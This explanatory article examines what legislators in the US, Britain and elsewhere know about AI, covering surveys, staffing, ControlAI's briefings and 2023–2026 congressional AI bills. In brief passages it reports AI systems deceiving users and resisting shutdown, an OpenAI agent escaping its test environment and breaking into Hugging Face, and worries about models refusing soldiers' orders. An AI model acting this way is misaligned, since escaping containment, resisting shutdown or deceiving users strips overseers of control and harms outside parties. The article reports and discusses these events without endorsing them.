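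The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the job. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by GAO from 2002 to 2019, or fewer than one a year. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for 140, and by 2026 the team had more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

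The team does restore a permanent group of analysts independent of the companies, but it has no board of legislators to choose subjects and defend the work, and it belongs to an agency that mainly does audits. When Congress ordered an outside review of its science advice in 2018, the reviewers recommended strengthening GAO and the research service and adding a congressional science adviser. They did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because GAO was already building its own capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Zach Graves, a colleague of Samuel Hammond at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year. OTA's old budget was about $45 million in today's money, slightly less than Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying last year.

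Germany kept its version, a technology assessment office that has served its parliament since 1990. Within about six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the office had published a study of generative AI, one of the first by any parliament. This is a reason to keep such an office permanently, since a parliament that has to recruit a team after a new technology appears will lose much of that time. The office could tell members what language models were and how they might affect schools and workplaces, but lawmakers still had to make any binding rules.

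### Experts with something to sell

Many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the companies that build it. Hammond points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but makes its money selling chips, so its advice on export rules is hardly neutral. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies employ more than 350 lobbyists, or two for every three members of Congress.

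Relying on interest groups for information does seem to affect what congressional staff believe. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey in which senior staff consistently misjudged what their members' constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. The survey measured beliefs about public opinion, not technology, and staff with certain views may seek out those groups in the first place. Still, if lobbying can distort what aides believe about voters, it could presumably also distort what they believe about a model's safety tests.

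Kao and Ji's 40% also includes some of this outside influence. If a lobbyist gives the same aide ideas or fully drafted bills as the aide moves from office to office, their method credits the lobbyist's work to the aide. Some of the influence they attribute to staff may therefore come from the people who brief them.

Fellowships are a popular way to bring in technical people quickly. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress puts technologists directly into members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation trains congressional staff and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say that the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. A fellow who hopes for a job at an AI company next year has a reason to treat it leniently,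 even if nobody asks for a favour.

Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. That seems right in the short term. Someone who has worked on training models may know which safety claims are hard to check, and a career civil servant might not. But if the outsider is the only person in the office who can follow the subject, nobody else can notice a slanted briefing.

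The usual answer is that permanent public staff can supply the expertise. An analyst with a long career in a public office doesn't need a company's goodwill, can compare what rival companies say, and will remember whether last year's assurances turned out to be true. The analyst can also help a legislator make sense of what fellows and lobbyists say. Kosar describes the analyst as a broker who can tell legislators "what they're not being told".

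Low pay makes this hard. The average of $45,000 covers all of a member's personal staff, including the people who answer the phones, so it understates what a specialist could earn. But no congressional office could match a leading AI company's salary and shares. Governments can make exceptions to their pay rules, as Britain did for AISI. Public service also offers things that companies don't, such as influence over law and the freedom to criticise any company. These will attract some good people, though probably not the best researchers in the field. Kosar doesn't think the best are needed, as long as the staff know a good deal more than the average legislator.

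With better staff, Congress would still see only what developers choose to share about unreleased models, unless the law requires disclosure. Congress also cannot simply rely on the executive branch's experts. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models, answers to the Commerce Department, and an administration that opposes a bill has little reason to help Congress write it.

A leader with good advisers must also decide what to do when the advisers disagree. Suppose a company says that its new model is safe to release, and a public analyst says that the company's tests missed the most dangerous uses. A minister with no technical training can still ask who ran the tests, what result would have stopped the release, and who gains if the release goes ahead. Asking these questions requires some idea of how companies test AI, but not a degree in machine learning. A minister who doesn't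 know that tests can miss things may not ask these questions, and will probably side with whichever adviser sounds more confident.

Leaders also decide whether they will have advisers. Congress sets the budgets of its own support agencies, but Kosar says that few members argue for more staff because voters tend to think Congress has too many already. Members may therefore know what expertise they lack and still choose not to pay for it.

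## What politicians know about AI

Few of the American and British politicians surveyed about AI have claimed to understand it well. The surveys with the most direct questions about this date from 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was either unreleased or a few months old. Those results are now out of date, and the newer surveys are either small or use different questions.

### Surveys from 2021 to 2023

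*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Each survey used a new random sample. The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents, so the results don't directly cover state legislators or Congress.

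Over both years, 52% of the officials disagreed that they would feel "adequately informed" if they currently had to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30% agreed. Most (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave many of them little reason to study AI.

The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support grew most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. Yet officials' expectations about specific effects, such as lost jobs or more surveillance, did not change significantly, and Hatz and colleagues conclude that the surge of attention to AI had not made officials more confident. It can be sensible to want rules for something one doesn't understand, as most people do for aircraft, but writing those rules takes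 more knowledge.

British MPs were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a poll that YouGov ran in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Of the 108 MPs who took part, 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. With so small a sample, the second figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Only 6% thought that existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, as Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, although the government was then planning to leave AI to them.

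For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 US state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices responded, just under 2%. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% wanted AI to be carefully managed. Legislators with no interest in AI probably ignored the invitation, so support among all legislators may be lower.

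### Newer surveys

In March 2026, 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered an anonymous six-question poll on AI, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% state regulation. Among Republicans, 40% wanted state regulation, 28% federal regulation and 8% none, while 24% were undecided. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one or two changed answers would shift them noticeably.

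The Ohio answers suggest that politicians have adopted AI as a tool faster than they have formed views on governing it. Using AI is also poor evidence of understanding it. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and a Swedish university found signs of undisclosed AI use in the language of British parliamentary texts, but a member can have a chatbot draft a motion without knowing how companies build or test chatbots.

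Zambia's National Assembly sent a questionnaire to all its members and staff before designing a training course. *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026), the Inter-Parliamentary Union's notes from an April meeting of parliamentary officials, reports that 59% of respondents said they understood the ethical issues AI raises, 47% said they understood the privacy issues, and 92% wanted continuous training. The figures combine members and staff, so they may overstate or understate what members know. The same exercise revealed widespread misconceptions about AI, which is a reason to doubt the 59%.

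Demand for training seems to be high elsewhere too. In South Africa, Stellenbosch University's *SU Policy Innovation Lab helps equip Parliament for AI* (2026) reports that more than 200 MPs had recently taken the university's AI course. At the April meeting, a participant from the British Parliament had the impression that about a third of its members and staff were enthusiastic about AI, a third were curious but unsure how to use it, and a third dismissed it as hype. An Austrian official recognised the pattern but thought the last group was smaller in Vienna. He added that an 88-year-old science and technology researcher had been especially good at drawing reluctant colleagues into discussions.

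### Age, confidence and tested knowledge

These surveys provide little evidence on whether older politicians know less. When Hatz and colleagues reported how informed respondents felt, they broke down the answers by party and year but not by age. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators their age and how much they had heard about AI, but their analysis compares parties, not age groups.

Hatz and colleagues included age when they analysed local officials' opinions about AI's effects and about policy. Their sample is useful for this because the median respondent, born between 1956 and 1960, was older than the median member of the US House. The only opinion with a statistically significant link to age was about surveillance, which older officials expected AI to increase slightly less, by 0.01 points per year of age on a five-point scale. The researchers call this very close to zero, but it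 adds up to 0.3 points between officials 30 years apart, about as large as the gap between men and women on AI's effect on mental health. Age had no detectable link with support for regulating AI or with any specific policy, while party had a strong link with most of them. This is evidence against the idea that older politicians want different AI rules, at least in local government in 2022 and 2023.

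Neither politicians' opinions about AI nor their confidence shows how much they know about it. A legislator with a computing degree may feel poorly informed because she knows how much researchers still dispute, while a colleague who has used a chatbot for a few speeches may feel well informed. A survey that relies on self-ratings could therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the general public, tested people's knowledge with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. It counted only people who got all three right as highly knowledgeable. Giving politicians the same quiz would be better than asking them how informed they feel, although a regular newspaper reader could pass it without being able to judge a company's safety tests.

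*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), a Cornell University release, describes a field experiment in which Sarah Kreps and colleagues tested legislators, without telling them, using emails written by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The lawmakers' difficulty is evidence about their behaviour, but spotting machine-written text is hard for everyone, including people who build the models.

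### Stories and expert information

Politicians who know little about a subject will learn more only if something first gets their attention. Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment on what gets legislators' attention in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, about one for every state legislator in the country.

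Each office received one of six emails at random. Some contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, a comparison group, gave only background about the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators that December.

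Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison group, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), their later article for a general audience, gives the figure for stories as 30%. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices in the comparison group had engaged, about 13 of every 100 would have engaged after receiving either a story or expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition.

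The offices were randomly assigned their emails, so the emails almost certainly caused the difference. Clicks don't show what the offices learned, because an aide may have done the clicking, and an office that opened a fact sheet may not have read it. Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators "get up to speed quickly", but clicks alone can't establish that.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did offices in states that had done little on AI before. The legislatures with the fewest staff arguably needed the information most, but they responded least. A shortage of aides limits Congress's access to advice, and it also seems to limit how many state legislators notice free advice when it arrives.

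Stories also seem to work on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on drug policy that sent emails with and without personal stories to legislators already active on the issue. Lobbyists on every side of AI policy can use stories, and none of these experiments tested whether legislators respond less to a misleading story than to a fair one.

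### What ControlAI found in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tried to inform politicians in person. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, has written two accounts of it. The later one, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers September 2024 to February 2026, when she held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the briefings, and only their staff attended the other 14. By her breakdown, 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

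García Martínez estimates in the earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), that 80% to 85% of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of them had done no more than use a chatbot now and then for basic tasks. Their staff knew slightly more. MPs typically have three to five aides, who mostly handle constituency problems, and some peers have none. Her estimate is consistent with the 23% of MPs who told YouGov that they understood AI's implications. She had talked with the politicians at length, which makes her estimate more credible, but her campaign offers briefings and so has a reason to find that people need them.

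Her examples are more informative than the percentage because they show which facts people were missing. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. One was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. A staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". In Washington, an advocate quoted by García Martínez met a member of Congress who did not know that people can't simply look inside a large language model and read how it works.

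Such gaps could lead to bad law. A legislator who thinks engineers write every behaviour into a model might draft a bill ordering companies to remove dangerous behaviours, which developers do not yet know how to do reliably. But a person of any age can learn these facts in one of ControlAI's 45-minute briefings.

### Counting signatures

At each briefing, ControlAI asked the politician to support a public statement. It cites the warning by scientists and company leaders that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed, although staff and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

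The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. The total passed 100 by February 2026 and reached 125 by 5 May. Of these, 93 were members of the Commons and the Lords, in almost equal numbers, and 32 were members of the devolved legislatures. The ban that MPs and peers urged on Burnham in the autumn goes further than this statement.

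García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that a politician understands the issue. She has good reason to prefer signatures to compliments, since parliamentarians are usually polite to visitors. But a politician can also sign a statement out of trust in a colleague, and this seems to have become more common as the campaign grew. ControlAI also builds its briefings around short lines that politicians can repeat, such as the idea that AI is "grown, not built". A parliamentarian can remember and repeat such a line without understanding it.

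The campaign's own figures suggest that many signatories had no briefing before they signed. lgonza and a co-author posted the figures in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible. They count just over 160 meetings and say that 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Even if every meeting had been a first briefing with a different politician who was not already a supporter, only about 80 would have signed afterward. The other 45 or so signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting.

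Lgonza and a co-author conclude that the campaign is among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. They are not independent judges, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all of this. They also take much of their data from ControlAI and argue that it deserves more funding.

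Their comparison is still useful, because it gives figures for eight other campaigns. The clearest way to compare speed is to count only MPs, which leaves out the Lords and the devolved legislatures:

| Campaign | What it asked MPs to support | MPs who signed | Approximate length | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 |
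| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

By this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and slower than the other two campaigns. García Martínez also dates ControlAI's first briefings to September 2024, three months before the assessment's count begins, which would lower its rate further. The assessment is more convincing about how unfamiliar the subject was. Most MPs already knew the causes behind the climate campaigns and the push for a referendum, and a poll before the People's Pledge began found 61% public support for a referendum. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and warned of a danger that few MPs had heard of. The Big Ask's signatures were also on a parliamentary motion, which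 commits an MP to very little.

Even a very fast campaign would not prove that briefings change minds, because the people who accepted a meeting were already somewhat interested in AI, and nobody recorded the views of those who refused. News about deepfakes and the pace of AI progress also made the subject harder to ignore during the same months, as García Martínez acknowledges.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer found a way around these problems in a study of state legislators. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how he prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a Southern US state, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each one on four bills picked at random. He could then compare a legislator's positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others. ControlAI could do something similar by choosing at random which parliamentarians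 to approach first, then asking them and those not yet approached the same factual questions a few months later.

### From signatures to debates

Some signatories have also backed legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, so it is better evidence of the campaign's influence than of what the MPs know about AI.

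Campaigners have shaped debates as well. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI, another campaign, for helping him or her prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers hear mainly from industry. Lgonza and a co-author count 314 AI-related meetings between companies or their allies and ministers at Britain's technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, with 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Parliamentarians also told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. If campaigners and companies do most of the explaining, what politicians know about AI will depend a good deal on which of them sought meetings.

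Peers raised the threat from superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. They repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans and whether it would consider a prohibition. A month earlier, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan had written in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

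Members of the House of Lords are about 70 years old on average, far older than MPs. Yet peers took 35% of ControlAI's first briefings and supplied about as many signatures as MPs did. This suggests that old age doesn't make politicians uninterested in new dangers from technology.

The peers' signatures are weak evidence against the idea that older politicians ignore AI. ControlAI does not report the ages of the peers who signed, and they may be younger than the rest. Age aside, peers also differ from MPs in having no constituents and never facing an election, so they can more easily spend time on a danger that most voters have not yet raised.

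## The US Congress, 2023–2026

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the only member of the US Congress with a master's degree in AI. In The Seattle Times' *As AI booms, lawmakers struggle to understand the technology*, he complained that most of his colleagues did not know what AI was. He kept having to explain that the main dangers would not come from "evil robots with red lasers coming out of their eyes". Another member, Jake Auchincloss, argued for regulation in a speech that a chatbot had written.

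Over the next three and a half years, members of Congress had more chances to learn about AI than most politicians anywhere. They still passed no law that binds the developers of frontier AI. Members' old age and lack of training might explain this, but so might party politics, the interests of a few leaders, or the election calendar.

### How members tried to learn

In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Company heads, academics, union leaders and campaigners briefed senators behind closed doors. Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg attended the opening session. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a policy roadmap. It called for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on non-military AI research and left most decisions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

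House leaders appointed a task force in 2024 with 12 members from each party. Obernolte chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who has a degree in computer science. The task force published its findings at the end of that year in a document with 253 pages and 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. All 24 members backed the recommendations. Lieu and Obernolte did not introduce their bill to write many of them into law until 2026, as Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reports.

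Members could also learn less formally through an AI Caucus, which brought in experts. Its Democratic chair, Anna Eshoo, described it to reporters in 2024 as a safe place to ask questions. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande said in the same TRT World article that members also have lobbyists "banging down their door to give them briefings".

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. The Associated Press reported that members raised whatever worried them most, including chatbots handling federal data, AI-made pornography, energy use, and models that might refuse to let soldiers fire. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us but wanted serious federal funding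 for safety research. Members had become more worried since 2023, but one session on so many subjects could not have taught them much about any of them.

These efforts may have reached few people beyond those who took part. In March 2026, Don Beyer guessed that perhaps 25 House members follow AI policy seriously, almost exactly the number who served on the task force, which had finished its work 15 months earlier.

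### What became law

The main AI law of the period is the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. That December, Congress also passed its annual defence act, which includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither law sets rules for how companies test frontier models or when they must hold one back.

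In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a House proposal that would have blocked most state and local AI rules for ten years.

Members have introduced hundreds of other AI bills. The pace quickened in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several bills from the weeks around OpenAI's admission of the break-in. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

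By December 2026 three proposals dealt with frontier AI more broadly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
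|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast models' abilities grow |

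Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect outsiders. It would also let CAISI require companies to keep a set level of human oversight, which in effect means CAISI could forbid a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI. The sponsors present the act as a minimum that states may exceed. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

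The draft's weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, which is very optimistic, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face break-in. Beyer released the text on 2 December and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends about a month after that, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

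### The members who don't use AI

Otterbein and colleagues asked politicians in September 2026 about their own use of AI, and several who had never tried it held senior committee posts. Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". James Risch, 83, who chairs Foreign Relations, does not use it personally. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, thought he never had. Rosa DeLauro, 83, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a "primer on AI". Other members had encountered AI only by accident, in a Google search or on their phone. Maxine Waters, 88, could not remember whether she had used it.

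Energy and Commerce handles the FRONTIER Act, and Appropriations helps set CAISI's funding. Democrats won the House in November, so Pallone and DeLauro are in line to chair those committees in January.

The youngest member of Congress among these non-users and near non-users was Tim Kaine, at 68. This is weaker evidence that older politicians avoid AI than it appears, because the reporters did not say how many people they asked or how many of them use AI regularly. They also paid particular attention to influential members, who tend to be old because influence in Congress grows with years of service. A random sample of members of all ages would be a fairer test.

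The answers started an argument about whether lawmakers who oversee AI need to use it themselves. One House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said that anyone overseeing AI "has to be someone who's a regular user". Rob Flaherty, a 35-year-old Democratic strategist, argued that politicians have to understand what AI can do before they can decide what to do about it. Kaine replied that he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more. Pallone's spokesperson compared AI to heroin, saying people can know heroin should be regulated without trying it.

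Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, answered in NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) that "nobody thinks heroin has an upside to be preserved". He has a point, since a rule for AI has to weigh benefits as well as harms, and people who use a tool have a better sense of its benefits. But Pallone is right about the dangers. Legislators can't learn how a model behaves in a test of its hacking ability by spending an hour with a chatbot, so they depend on test results whether or not they use AI at home.

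Using AI regularly probably helps members of Congress most in judging how fast it is improving. Kaine said the only AI he really knew was a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone with only that experience could easily conclude that the warnings about frontier models are exaggerated. Kaine's reading may protect him from that mistake, but a colleague who has neither read about AI nor experimented with it has no such protection.

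The Senate's rules also make it hard to learn about AI by using it. In the spring of 2026 its sergeant at arms, who oversees cybersecurity, allowed staff three chat tools and no agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, like the one involved in the Hugging Face incident. House rules are looser and allow tools from four companies for particular purposes. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, told NPR that the sergeant at arms has reason to move slowly, because whoever holds the post would be blamed if something went wrong. At least one senator, Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, wants to go faster. He said his office has an AI staffer named Albert, but the office did not answer when NPR asked whether Albert complies with the rules.

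### Congress's AI-written text

Members who never open a chatbot may still publish AI-written text, because aides write much of what goes out in their names. Decker's analysis of the last two Congresses used software to detect AI-written text. In the most recent three months, the software classed a quarter of the documents submitted to the Congressional Record as AI-generated. About 3% of floor speeches were largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written tributes and commentary that members submit without delivering them.

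The House used AI far more than the Senate. Decker attributes part of the difference to House members being younger and submitting more extensions of remarks, and suspects that the rest comes from staff, since newer members used AI more. Little evidence supports that suspicion now that Decker has withdrawn the finding about aides who change offices, although the article still states that finding near the top. The chambers' different rules on AI tools may also contribute, as a reader from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI in Congress, suggested in a comment.

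AI seems to have changed the wording of Congress's output more than its substance. The AI-written speeches were longer, and they were more socially progressive by about 30% of the gap between the parties, even after Decker allowed for each member's ideology. Decker thinks this reflects the style of the companies' models. The substantive bills did not change in the same way, and offices that used AI did not produce more of them. These findings depend on the software recognising AI text correctly and on Decker's use of Claude to score ideology.

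### Members of the same age

Pallone and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, are both 74. Pallone thinks he has never used AI, while Hickenlooper uses it "for everything" and could hardly believe that any senator didn't. Among Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, doubts that he has ever used AI, while Obernolte, 56, has a master's degree in AI. Andy Beshear, the Democratic governor of Kentucky, is 48 and uses AI only when Google summarises a search for him. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, is 79 and uses it every day.

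Beyer is the best example of an older politician learning the subject from scratch. He began evening classes around the age of 72 and enrolled in a master's in machine learning at George Mason University, where almost all his classmates are decades younger. He learned to write code and said it helped him think differently about how to work on legislation. In March 2026 MeriTalk described him as still a candidate for the degree. By the end of the year, at 76, he was a sponsor of the strongest of the three frontier proposals. The Hugging Face incident and warnings from company leaders also influenced him, so his studies don't fully explain his support.

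The case of Bernie Sanders, who is 85, bears on whether old politicians take advanced AI seriously, whatever tools they use themselves. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar, who is 37, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026), companies that broke the law could be broken up and their executives imprisoned for decades. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

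Even critics of this bill would find it hard to call Sanders slow to notice the danger, but they could more fairly criticize its definitions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the traits that would count as superintelligence, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to get into secured systems without permission. If one trait were enough, the ban would cover models that already exist, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. This drafting problem has little to do with Sanders's age, since the much younger Casar also put his name on the bill.

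Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, does not think youth will fix Congress. At the April roundtable he said he had no faith that it would set sensible limits, and he imagined the house on fire ten years later.

These examples show that age is a poor way to guess what a particular member knows. Journalists picked them out, so they can't be used to estimate how much AI use or concern falls with age on average.

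### How far one expert got

If Congress lacked personal expertise, Obernolte should have been able to supply some of it. He competed in AI contests as a teenager, studied engineering at Caltech and took his master's at UCLA, then left to run a video game company. His politics also suited the majority. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that he has stayed close to Trump, who has endorsed him several times. In early 2026 House Republicans made him their policy chair. Kevin Hern, his predecessor, said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* that Congress had "quite a deficiency" in AI.

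Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he persuaded Trahan, who said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, with two more members from each party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI announced its opposition within hours.

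The sponsors split the package into separate bills because a single bill, covering everything from research funding to teacher training, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

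After the elections, Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. As of 4 December, she and Obernolte were still talking, but he had not signed on to the new version.

His training may have improved the text. The original FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and placed heavier duties on developers that spent more on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This spares small firms, though a computing threshold can go out of date as developers learn to train strong models with less computing power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that not long ago a bipartisan bill this good would have been "a pipe dream". But Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the first draft, credited researchers, outside experts and campaigners for the improvements,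 so the bill's quality isn't clear evidence that having an expert legislator helps.

Expertise also did not settle the sponsors' disagreement over who should regulate AI. Obernolte argues that companies can't work under 50 different sets of state requirements. Beyer told a Washington conference in March 2026 that until Congress does something real, it would be "irresponsible not to let the states try", MeriTalk reports. The two have probably studied AI more than anyone else in the House, so more technical expertise in Congress would presumably not end the disagreement.

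### Party, leaders, money and the calendar

To find out what divides members of Congress on AI, Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, sorted 256 representatives and senators, about half of Congress, in June 2026 by whether they were generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She used their public statements and the bills they had sponsored, then emailed every member to check. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of the Republicans were critical, and fewer than 15% of the Democrats were positive.

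Mathur calls her method subjective, and the Democrats' share depends on it. Her first version classed a dozen more Democrats as critics, until anxious press aides told her that their bosses had more nuanced views. The database also omits members who had said nothing about AI. Still, a gap that wide would remain even if she had misclassified many members. Mathur did not break down the results by age, so her database can't show that age is irrelevant. Her results are consistent with the survey of local officials, in which support for AI rules was associated with party but not age.

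Party conflict is a weaker explanation for why Congress passed nothing that bound AI developers in 2023 and 2024. The parties largely agreed about AI then, as the task force's unanimous support for its recommendations suggests. They may have agreed easily because nobody had to vote on anything that would cost a company money.

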